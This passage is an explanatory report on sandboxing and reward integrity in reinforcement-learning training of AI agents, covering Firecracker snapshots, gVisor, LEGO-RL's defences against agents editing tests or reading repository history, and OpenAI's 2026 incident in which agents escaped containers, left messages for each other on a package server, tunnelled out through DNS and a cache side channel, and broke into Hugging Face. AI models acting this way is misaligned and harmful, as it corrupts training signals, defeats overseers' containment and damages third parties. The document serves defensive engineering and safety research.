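Brooker (2022), one of Firecracker's designers, points out that machines restored from the same snapshot start with identical memory and processor registers. This is a problem because many systems depend on each machine generating unique values, for example to label requests or database records.

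Random numbers are the main difficulty. Software usually generates them by applying a formula to a starting value called a *seed*. Two copies with the same seed generate the same sequence of numbers, so a program in one copy can predict the "random" values in the other.

This could go wrong with the access tokens that Amazon gives its sandboxes, for example. If the helper created its token before the snapshot, all sixteen copies would have the same one. A program that found its own token could control the other copies if the network allowed it to reach them.

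Firecracker addresses part of the problem with a virtual device called VMGenID. On every restore, Firecracker writes a new random 16-byte value into the guest's memory and notifies the guest kernel, which uses the value to refresh its random number generator. Linux has supported this since version 5.18, according to Firecracker's *random for clones*. The slides for AWS's 2024 conference talk *#SNAPSAFETY* call the mechanism "slightly racy", since it depends on the guest handling the notification in time.

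Refreshing the kernel's random number generator does not refresh generators outside the kernel. Chalios (2022) notes in *#snapsafe* that those generators and stored identifiers stay identical after cloning. For example, a Python process that chose its seed before the snapshot still has that seed afterwards. AWS has a Lambda service that starts microVMs from customers' snapshots, and its documentation, *Working with snapshots*, therefore tells developers to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after a microVM starts. AWS also supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

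Identical seeds can be useful in RL. If a test uses random inputs, sharing a seed gives all sixteen programs the same inputs, which makes their rewards easier to compare. Before grading, Amazon checks that each sandbox has the intended hash seed, a setting that can affect the order in which Python processes some collections. A developer might therefore fix the seeds for tests but generate new tokens and keys in every copy.

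Snapshots also save any secrets in memory. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposes MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, an interface that lets a program mark memory for erasure before the system saves it. A simpler precaution for RL is to take the snapshot before any credentials or hidden tests enter the microVM. DeepSeek's agents build task environments that later rollouts reuse, and its platform removes leftover data before saving a disk snapshot so that reference answers don't end up in the image.

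An older guide from Firecracker's developers labelled snapshots a developer preview and advised against using them in production without a way to guarantee secrecy and uniqueness. Even fresh secrets offer little protection on an untrusted worker, because its owner can snapshot the running microVM and examine the file.

### Speed and memory in 2020

Agache and colleagues tested an early version of Firecracker on a physical server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why running a separate virtual machine for each program became practical.

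A microVM started running application code in under 125 milliseconds, and one host could create up to 150 microVMs a second. When the team launched 50 at a time, 99% of those configured in advance booted within 146 milliseconds. Booting this fast required a Linux kernel with most drivers removed. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't emulate.

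At 150 microVMs a second, each of the sixteen machines in the example could create its 256 in under two seconds. Even if every test run had its own microVM, each machine would need 3,840, which would take about 26 seconds to create in a 25-minute step. Loading Python and the repository would take more time, but a snapshot avoids that work.

The Firecracker process used about 3 MB beyond the memory assigned to the guest, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. For 256 microVMs, this overhead totals less than 1 GB with Firecracker and more than 33 GB with QEMU. These figures exclude the guest's own kernel and cached files, which use memory already assigned to the guest.

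Disk access was the main weakness. The server's disks could handle more than 340,000 small reads a second, but a Firecracker guest was limited to about 13,000 because Firecracker processed them one at a time. Network speed was about 15 gigabits a second, a third of the host's speed. The team expected to fix the disk limit, so it is worth measuring a current version before rejecting Firecracker on these grounds.

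### MicroVMs in DeepSeek's training

DeepSeek's DSec platform has run the sandboxes for RL training and evaluation of the company's models from V3.2 to V4.1. Huang and colleagues report that one unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has held about 380,000 at once. These totals include containers, microVMs and other types. A sample from one week in early 2026 contained more than 1.5 million containers and 390,000 microVMs, which suggests that microVMs are a large minority.

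DeepSeek uses microVMs for tasks where a shared kernel is too weak a boundary, such as security exercises, and for tasks that need more of an operating system than a container provides. For example, an agent may need to run Docker inside its sandbox. Most ordinary software-engineering tasks run in containers.

DeepSeek's containers run inside larger virtual machines. The virtual machine helps protect the physical machine from a container that breaks out, but the containers inside it still share a kernel. Giving each program its own microVM protects the other rollouts as well as the physical machine.

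The unit's machines average about 1.6 TB of memory each, so the 800 microVMs that DeepSeek has run on one machine would have roughly 2 GB apiece. Processor time is less of a constraint, because about 90% of microVMs use at most 5% of the processor capacity they request.

Memory runs short because the host and each guest may keep separate copies of the same disk data, and because guests don't automatically return memory they have stopped using. In a test, letting microVMs share the host's copy of common files reduced peak memory use by 40.2%. Having guests find and report unused memory barely changed the peak but reduced total use over time by 21.2%. Both methods use virtual devices that Firecracker did not offer in 2020, so the monitor now has more code that a hostile guest could reach.

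Huang and colleagues say that microVMs start more slowly than containers but don't give a start-up time. They also explain how DeepSeek uses snapshots to pause rollouts. When another job takes over the GPUs, the model can't choose its next action, and its sandboxes would sit idle while occupying memory. DSec saves each microVM's memory and state to a snapshot, ends its Firecracker process, and restores the microVM when the next request for it arrives. If DSec restores each of these snapshots only once, no two microVMs share a seed or a token.

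Cloning would save DeepSeek less time than it would in the example. At least half of its microVM images served only one sandbox within a job, whereas each task in the example has sixteen identical starting points.

Other developers have trained at scale without microVMs. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which describes a coding model, reports more than 10,000 simultaneous container sandboxes.

### Flaws and side channels

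Both gVisor and Firecracker have had security flaws. In 2018 gVisor's developers corrected the system-call filter that confines it on the host (CVE-2018-16359). In 2019 Firecracker's developers fixed a buffer overflow in its virtual socket device in versions 0.18.1 and 0.19.1 (CVE-2019-18960). The jailer exists for flaws like this overflow, since an attacker who takes over the Firecracker process still has to get past the jailer's restrictions.

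A virtual machine does not prevent side channels either. For public clouds, Agache and colleagues recommend turning off hyperthreading, a feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time. They also advise against sharing files between microVMs because shared files would allow timing attacks.

DeepSeek gives up some of this protection to fit more microVMs on a machine. It shares files between them and leaves hyperthreading on, although it keeps unrelated programs off the cores of tasks that need fast responses. This is reasonable for a company running its own model's programs on its own machines. The shared files are general software, so the timing of access to them would probably reveal little about hidden tests. A provider hosting competing developers would need stricter settings and could not count on the same density or speed.

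### gVisor or a microVM?

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a comparison of the two systems with ordinary containers, places them on a spectrum according to how much work they move out of the host's kernel. For RL, the practical differences are these:

| | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|
| Code that faces the attacker | The Sentry, then the few host calls it may make | The guest kernel, then KVM and Firecracker's virtual devices |
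| Compatibility | Imitates Linux, with some gaps | Runs a real Linux kernel, with few devices |
| Start-up | Tens of milliseconds | Under 125 milliseconds in 2020 |
| Input and output | Slower with many small files and with networking | File calls stay in the guest; disk and network were well below host speed in 2020 |
| GPU support | Some NVIDIA GPUs, through the host's driver | None in the 2020 design |
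| Hardware virtualisation | Not required | Required |

The start-up figures come from different machines and measure different things, so they don't show that gVisor is faster in practice.

gVisor makes most sense on rented machines that don't offer hardware virtualisation, especially for short programs that mostly calculate. Since Tencent's fixes, wrong rewards are much less of a reason to avoid it.

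A microVM is the better choice when the developer controls physical machines and the tasks rely heavily on the kernel. An agent that installs system software, runs Docker or practises attacks may use parts of Linux that gVisor doesn't imitate. A microVM gives it a complete kernel of its own to use or break. The processor also enforces part of the boundary, which matters most when the developer expects programs to search for weaknesses.

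Whether Firecracker can be used often depends on the rented machine. Most cloud machines are already virtual machines, and running Firecracker inside one requires *nested virtualisation*, which means the provider lets a virtual machine start others inside it. Many providers don't offer this, and the same requirement makes microVMs awkward to run inside a confidential VM. The alternative is to rent a whole physical machine. Yan and colleagues cite the need for nested virtualisation in explaining why Amazon's training sandboxes still share the host's kernel. They didn't adopt gVisor either, noting that it only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic.

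## LEGO-RL: keeping tests and rewards out of the code's reach

A program can stay inside its microVM and still corrupt training. If the tests are in the same sandbox, the program can rewrite them without touching the host, and the trainer then receives a pass for a bug the program didn't fix. Preventing this requires a second boundary, between the program and whatever grades it. The goal is *reward integrity*, which means that a rollout earns a high reward only by doing the task.

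### How training reinforces a false pass

Suppose one of the 256 tasks in the example is to fix a bug. Of its sixteen rollouts, two fix the bug, one rewrites the tests so that they pass, and thirteen fail. The average reward is 3/16, so the three passing rollouts each receive an advantage of +0.81 and the others each receive −0.19. The update reinforces the cheating rollout as much as each real fix because the advantage is computed only from the reward.

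On a harder task, where no rollout finds the fix, only the cheating rollout passes. It receives +0.94, the same as a pass invented by a dishonest worker would. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve. If cheating spreads to fifteen of the sixteen rollouts, the one honest failure receives −0.94.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles and have access to the file that checks their answers. In one variant, the prompt told them that overriding the checking function would make any answer pass. Two small models trained this way used the loophole nearly 100% of the time. The experiment shows how thoroughly models can learn to exploit a loophole they are told about, but it gives little evidence of how often they would discover one themselves.

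OpenAI found a case of discovery in its own training while investigating why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an earlier training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent was supposed to only send inputs to the hidden library and compare outputs. A flaw in the setup let it reach where the library was stored, and it copied the original into its submission. It received a positive reward, and training reinforced the behavior.

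OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was simpler, with agents finding answers on public websites or in version history. The review can't show how much any single reward contributed, but the arithmetic above predicts such a rise.

### What agents did before LEGO-RL had defences

A *harness* is the software that turns a model into an agent by writing its prompts, running the commands it requests and returning the output. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a system for training models inside existing harnesses, such as Claude Code, without rewriting the harnesses. The system gives each rollout a fresh sandbox containing a code repository. Tests at the end of the rollout produce a reward of 1 or 0.

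During development, the team found six ways in which rewards went wrong. The rates come from before it added the defences.

| Problem | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the hidden tests and undo the edits |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Set separate network limits for each stage |
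| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| Grader needs the network | Not measured | Package everything that grading needs |
| Repository is only partly built | Not measured | Report a failed setup instead of a reward of 0 |

An agent that reads the history may not have found the fix there, so the first rate may overstate successful cheating. The last three problems can occur without cheating. If the grader applies the reference fix before running the tests, an agent that did nothing passes. An agent whose honest edits conflict with that fix could fail, and the training update would then favor doing nothing.

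### How the defences work

**Network limits.** The harness runs inside the sandbox and has to contact the model, so LEGO-RL can't cut off all network access. Instead, a *sidecar*, a companion process with privileges the agent lacks, controls the firewall rules. It can apply different rules while the agent works and while the tests run, and the agent can't change either set. This blocks direct downloads of the reference fix, but the agent might still get around the rules through a permitted service that can itself reach the internet.

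**Repository history.** Training tasks often come from bugs that a project's developers have already fixed. To build a task, someone copies the project's repository and moves the copy back to the version just before the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that Git, the usual version-control software, deletes nothing in this step, so the fix can remain in Git's internal storage, where the agent could find it. LEGO-RL reduces the history to a single version while the agent works. It restores the rest before grading because some projects need it then, for example because their build tools work out a version number from it.

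**Hidden tests.** LEGO-RL keeps the tests, the grading script and the reference fix outside the sandbox until the agent has finished, then uploads them. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends the same timing because an agent can generally read anything built into its task's image. The grading script resets the test files, adds the hidden tests and runs them. LEGO-RL rewards the rollout if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

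**Test dependencies.** The image already contains the software that the tests need, so a failed download can't make a correct solution fail. In a comparison of 50 pairs, median grading time was higher with the packaged software (3.81 seconds) than without it (2.72 seconds). Du and colleagues keep it because it makes rewards reproducible.

Models still look for answers that have been hidden. Gui tested recent models on 20 tasks from Linux and two other large projects, after cutting off network access and removing all later versions of the code. Nearly every model tried to recover the fix, first from the commit history, then from Git's internal storage, and finally from the rest of the disk. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks, where, by the arithmetic above, training reinforces cheating most strongly.

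Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. Gui observed only finished models, so the experiment can't establish that, but OpenAI's findings make it plausible. Gui also puts searches of installed packages in the most severe category, but one of the 20 tasks was about a package dependency, so some of the behavior may be innocent.

Cleaning a repository is easy to get wrong, so it's worth trying to exploit the result before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the Chinese company Xiaomi's model, describes a "hack agent" that searched the prepared environments for leaks. The team fixed the leaks and reran the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit. A model that becomes more capable during training may still find one that the hack agent missed.

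### Did the defences improve training?

Du and colleagues trained the same model separately in three harnesses on 2,699 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from repositories that the training tasks did not use. The best scores rose from 64.0% to 70.4% with OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% with Claude Code, and from 57.2% to 66.6% with OpenCode. Each result comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

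Du and colleagues report no experiment that isolates how much the reward defences contributed to these gains. Their controlled comparison of training runs varied task difficulty. Training on tasks chosen for moderate difficulty raised the average validation score to 67.1%, while training on a random sample of the same size produced no improvement. Their other comparisons measured startup speed. They also don't report how often the model cheated once the defences were in place.

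The case for the defences therefore rests on how they work, since an agent can't copy a fix that isn't there. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the defences and one without, and grade both in a clean environment. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a smaller experiment on whether leaky tests harm training, which found a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. It used short Python exercises, where a model has far fewer places to look for answers than in a whole repository.

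### One task graded in two ways

In the bug-fix task, the agent might edit the source code, change a test and stop with a process still running.

If grading happens in the same sandbox, a script like LEGO-RL's undoes the change to the test and adds the hidden tests. But unless the grader stops the leftover process, that process could read the hidden tests or interfere with the result. The agent might also have altered the Python installation that runs the tests. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* cites an audit of five public benchmarks that found over 15% of tasks open to reward hacking, in some cases through altered standard libraries or replaced system programs.

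A grader in the agent's container can be protected from tampering, but this takes a long list of precautions, and the list can miss tricks that its designers didn't think of. The grader in *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stops leftover processes and checks that nobody has modified the grading program. It also ignores repository settings that could hide an edit, and it takes the grade from its own output because the agent could have prepared a false results file.

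To grade in a fresh sandbox, the system copies out the changed source files and deletes everything else, including the leftover process and the altered Python installation. It then starts a clean copy of the original image, adds the submitted files and the hidden tests, and runs the tests there. The system doesn't copy the test file the agent changed, so neither that change nor any other outside the submitted files can affect the grade.

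Amazon's training system and the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both grade patches this way. Harbor (2026), the framework that LEGO-RL uses to run its tasks, added the option in May 2026 and now labels it the default on its *environment variables* page. Prime Intellect's documentation describes removing the agent's whole sandbox before separate grading begins.

The extra sandbox adds little time when rollouts are long. Across 3,699 rollouts in LEGO-RL, sandbox setup averaged 21.6 of 920.4 seconds, so a second setup of the same length would add about 2.3%. But the slowest 1% of setups took more than 275 seconds, and a few such delays could hold up a step that waits for every reward. The short programs in the example would need another 4,096 sandboxes per step, which Firecracker could create within seconds.

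The larger drawback is that the grader can't check anything outside the submitted files. Harbor warns that a separate grader can't inspect running processes, so a task that asks the agent to start a web server needs a different kind of test. An agent might also correctly install a missing package and still receive a reward of 0 because the system didn't copy the package.

### What a fresh sandbox cannot prevent

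The submitted code still has to run, and a test suite usually loads it into its own process, where the code may be able to read the tests or end the run early with a false success. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to inject malicious code into the evaluator's container.

It is safer to decide the result somewhere the code can't reach. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the grader runs outside the agent's sandbox, reads a single output folder and calculates the correct results from hidden data. For the short programs in the example, the worker could run each program on a test input and return the output, while the trainer kept the expected answers. Repository tests are harder to split this way because they often call the project's functions directly. On a rented machine, the owner controls the fresh sandbox, so they can still report a false output.

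Even with untampered grading in a clean sandbox, weak tests can reward a wrong solution. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared the patches' behavior with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. A difference isn't always an error, and Sonnet 5.5's patch disagreed with the reference fix on a case mentioned in the task description for only 21.8% of tasks.

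Wrong solutions also get into real training data. Rajan checked 873 rollouts that had passed their tests and been used to train a coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and two model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these labels. One patch recognized the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Fixing the seeds for tests has the drawback of allowing this trick.

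Better tests help, provided the developer checks them. A model wrote additional tests for Rajan, but the reference fix failed 61.9% of them, so those tests would have rejected correct work. Rajan therefore kept a test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses successful attacks to repair the grader, then checks that legitimate solutions still pass. According to Rajan, this cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

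The Beam team adds a model that checks every passing submission for cheating and gives any it flags a reward of 0. This can catch cheating that the tests miss, but the model can also miss a hack, which then keeps its full reward, or flag a correct program, which then gets none.

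## OpenAI's research sandboxes in 2026: what failed and what was rebuilt

A program that can't escape its sandbox or change its tests can still use any service the sandbox lets it contact. In OpenAI's research environment, one such service was a server that supplied software packages. Between May and July 2026, AI agents used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and in July some of them went on to break into Hugging Face.

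### The container service before July

OpenAI ran training and evaluation on an internal system called container-as-a-service (CaaS). As OpenAI describes it, each run had its own containers, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, so a program that took over its container would still be subject to the network rules. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could get web content through a controlled service called WebCache.

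Coding agents often need to install software, usually by downloading it from a public package registry. OpenAI didn't want its sandboxes to contact those registries directly, so it hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. When a sandbox requested a package, Artifactory could download it from the internet and pass it on.

Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them store files there as well as download them. Sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated could therefore reach each other and the internet through Artifactory. If the 4,096 programs in the example shared such a server, one of them could leave a solution there for its fifteen siblings, and the login alone would not show which program had left it.

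### The behavior began in training

On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't do the task as intended. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to do it and tried to make Artifactory contact outside addresses on its behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

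Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It left a note on Artifactory, the package server, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes on May 13 and added their own. The shared credential already allowed them to write files, so they didn't need a security flaw.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to internet addresses they chose. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they shared such methods on the message board, so an agent that couldn't find a way out by itself could copy another agent's method.

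WebCache had a different weakness, which was that agents could use a service meant for getting information from the web to change things there. Also on May 26, agents with permitted access to WebCache found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small web relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

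Training rewarded some of this behavior. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used them to take control of the machine's software and change the time, and it received a positive reward.

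When a task is broken or too hard for the model, no honest attempt can pass, so a method such as GRPO would strongly reinforce any rollout that passes by getting around the sandbox.

OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that they had increasingly probed the surrounding infrastructure during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the July break-in. The rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly constant throughout a run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messaging grew out of training agents to work together through an official collaboration tool.

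### The first rebuild

From late June, the activity continued in ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards its released models have.

On June 26, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to give the shared credential administrator access. They could soon run their own commands on the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another team had already seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats both as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that early signals could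 have led to an earlier response.

The agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable on July 4. The next day, responders found the unauthorized administrator access and took the server offline. They rebuilt it, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the flawed functions and limited the requests agents could make.

Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were using it to access the internet again. They also created a new message board by writing messages in folder names, which required no login. Removing the shared credential didn't stop the messages, because the server still accepted some changes from anyone who could connect to it.

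### July 9 and after

On July 9, an agent working on ExploitGym gained full administrator control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent did the same that night and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network control blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory, which the network rules still allowed it to contact.

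Once online, agents searched for solutions to their tasks and concluded that Hugging Face might host those solutions. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers by using flaws in its software and login tokens that other people had left exposed. They went from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The message board let agents build on each other's work, and it also changed what some of them were willing to do. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

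Much of this effort went into tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they had read the evaluation's public code and believed the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

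Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Artifactory stored container images as well as packages, and one agent got it to store an altered image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the altered image. This attack matters for RL because grading in a fresh sandbox doesn't remove the influence of the agent being graded if that agent can change the stored image the sandbox starts from.

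On July 19, agents found that a machine running Artifactory had a Linux kernel with a publicly known flaw, and used it to escape a container and take over the machine. From there they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. In a separate evaluation the same day, agents running another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators again. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

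### Which controls failed?

| Control | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Container around the agent | Two agents gained control of the virtual machine outside it on July 9 | Failed |
| Outbound network control | It refused a direct connection, but the agent went through Artifactory | Held, then bypassed |
| Package server as a limited route to the internet | Agents made it send other requests for them | Failed |
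| Separation between rollouts | Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory | Bypassed |
| Shared credential | Agents used it to write messages, then exploited a flaw to turn it into an administrator's | Failed |
| Host kernel under Artifactory's container | Agents exploited a publicly known flaw on July 19 | Failed |
| Security alerts | They detected activity on June 27, July 5 and July 19 | Worked, but the first response was inadequate |
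| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations | Absent |

A stronger sandbox would have helped little by itself. Agents reached the internet through Artifactory in May and again on July 8, before any agent is known to have broken out into a parent virtual machine. They did so from inside their sandboxes, using a service they had permission to contact, so the same flaw in Artifactory would have given them the same access from inside a microVM.

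The network control has a better record. On July 9 it stopped an agent that already had full control of its virtual machine, which is a good reason to enforce network rules outside the sandbox. But it failed to keep the agent offline because OpenAI had allowed traffic to a server that could reach the internet.

A sandbox's reach includes every service it can contact and, if those services have flaws, everything they can contact too. In August 2026, Prime Intellect found that a sandbox meant to be offline could reach the web through the server that ran its model. The connection to the model server is easy to overlook because an agent whose harness runs inside the sandbox, as in LEGO-RL, needs it to work.

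Before allowing a service, a developer should therefore ask where it can connect, what its credentials permit, and whether one rollout can leave anything there for another to read. The simplest solution is often to remove the connection. The programs in the example need no network if the worker copies each program and its test inputs into the sandbox and copies the output back. The developer can install any packages in the image in advance, as LEGO-RL does with the software its tests need.

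### What OpenAI rebuilt

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every research workload on CaaS, and at first denied all *egress* (network traffic that leaves a sandbox). It cut off access to Artifactory and later removed it from CaaS. Responders also deleted 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

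These measures also stopped a lot of legitimate research. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed workloads one by one. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

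OpenAI then began replacing the emergency measures with a more permanent design. Its main changes correspond closely to what went wrong:

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run high-risk model-written code in sandboxes based on virtual machines | Agents broke out of containers |
| Enforce network limits at the sandbox and, independently, across the cluster | One way around the outbound control was enough to reach the internet |
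| Isolate, restrict or replace supporting services | Artifactory forwarded requests and carried messages |
| Prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries | On July 19, agents created public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network |
| Monitor reasoning and actions in RL training and evaluations that use tools | Reasoning monitors did not cover the July evaluations |
| Build tools that stop evaluations by workload, agent or task | The evaluation continued for weeks after the first alert |

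The two network layers need to be independent. A sandbox-level rule protects little if a program can change it after breaking out, so the cluster-level rule must still apply after a program takes over the machine. But if both layers allow traffic to the same flawed server, an agent can use that server to get past both, so restricting supporting services is at least as important as adding the second layer.

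The new monitoring starts with classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it generates. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated systems that use more compute to review the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

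This pause rule may matter more than the new tools for stopping evaluations. On June 27, the responders knew which evaluation was responsible and decided not to stop it. The rule removes some of that discretion by requiring a pause when staff are unsure.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. If the estimate carried over, a developer that needs 100 GPUs to generate rollouts would need roughly 20 more to monitor them. This is a substantial amount of extra computing, especially compared with what it takes to remove a network connection that a task doesn't need.

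OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, so this is weaker evidence that the monitors work than catching a new form of misbehavior would be.

### The training run of September 20

Two months later, an agent in a training run reached the internet again. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) summarizes the account that OpenAI's alignment team published on September 25. The agent had to work out from clues who had written a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to contact search engines directly, but the network blocked it.

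The agent then turned to the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use to connect. The environment's DNS server forwarded lookups to the outside, so the agent sent questions to a public chatbot by putting them in its lookups.

Ray's documentation warns about this same gap. Like Artifactory, the lookup server was a supporting service with a connection to the outside.

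The monitoring system flagged the behavior in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should then have stopped automatically, but the shutdown mechanism failed, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. At the example's pace of 25 minutes a step, that delay allows six more training steps, so a trick that earned a reward could already have become more common.

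Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a later review found monitoring had also missed other attempts to use the same DNS route. Forkast's account of the July incident doesn't match OpenAI's, so this detail needs better confirmation.

OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers and limiting lookups to approved domains and record types. It said it would not resume training that model. This seems wise, since a model keeps what it has learned even after the developer closes the route it used.

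The company also paused other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it restarted RL training and internal inference for its frontier models on October 1.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where agents can still learn to search, browse and use applications. OpenAI had already begun using it when the September agent found a way out. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, most evaluations are also offline, and agents may communicate only with authorized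 agents.

An agent that uses stored pages can't damage a real website or send a secret to one. But the stored pages may still contain the answers to training tasks, so the developer has to remove those answers separately. Diario TI notes that the environment still needs some outside connections so that OpenAI can run and monitor its experiments. Each of these connections needs the same care as a package server.

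During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defenses with teams of agents running its models with the strongest hacking abilities. The agents worked on isolated copies of its infrastructure, with goals such as contacting an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary. OpenAI gave them source code and configuration details, which made the test harder on the defenses than an attack by an agent that has to discover this information itself.

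OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, groups the results into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and messages between isolated tasks. The escapes are a warning to anyone who relies on microVMs that strong models can find flaws in that boundary too.

Agents also communicated through a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data. One agent changed what the cache held, and another timed how long data took to load. This is a side channel like those that gVisor and Firecracker leave open, except that here both programs cooperate. Network rules can't block it because it uses no network traffic. Running sibling rollouts on separate physical processors would keep them from sharing a cache but make sandboxes more expensive. Engadget reports that OpenAI instead added monitoring checks for agents that try to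 collaborate.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They had not released a new version, so even people who promptly installed every official update still had the flaw, which is another reason not to depend on a single layer.

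OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out every route, and OpenAI says in the same statement that the test agents did reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and reserved computing power for continuous testing of this kind.

The company has also started to treat these tests as part of the case for continuing a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier RL run. It says OpenAI is still working towards a full *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxing alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous actions,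 rather than as sufficient protection by itself.

The evidence that the new containment works still comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

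## INTELLECT-2: checking the work of machines that anyone can contribute

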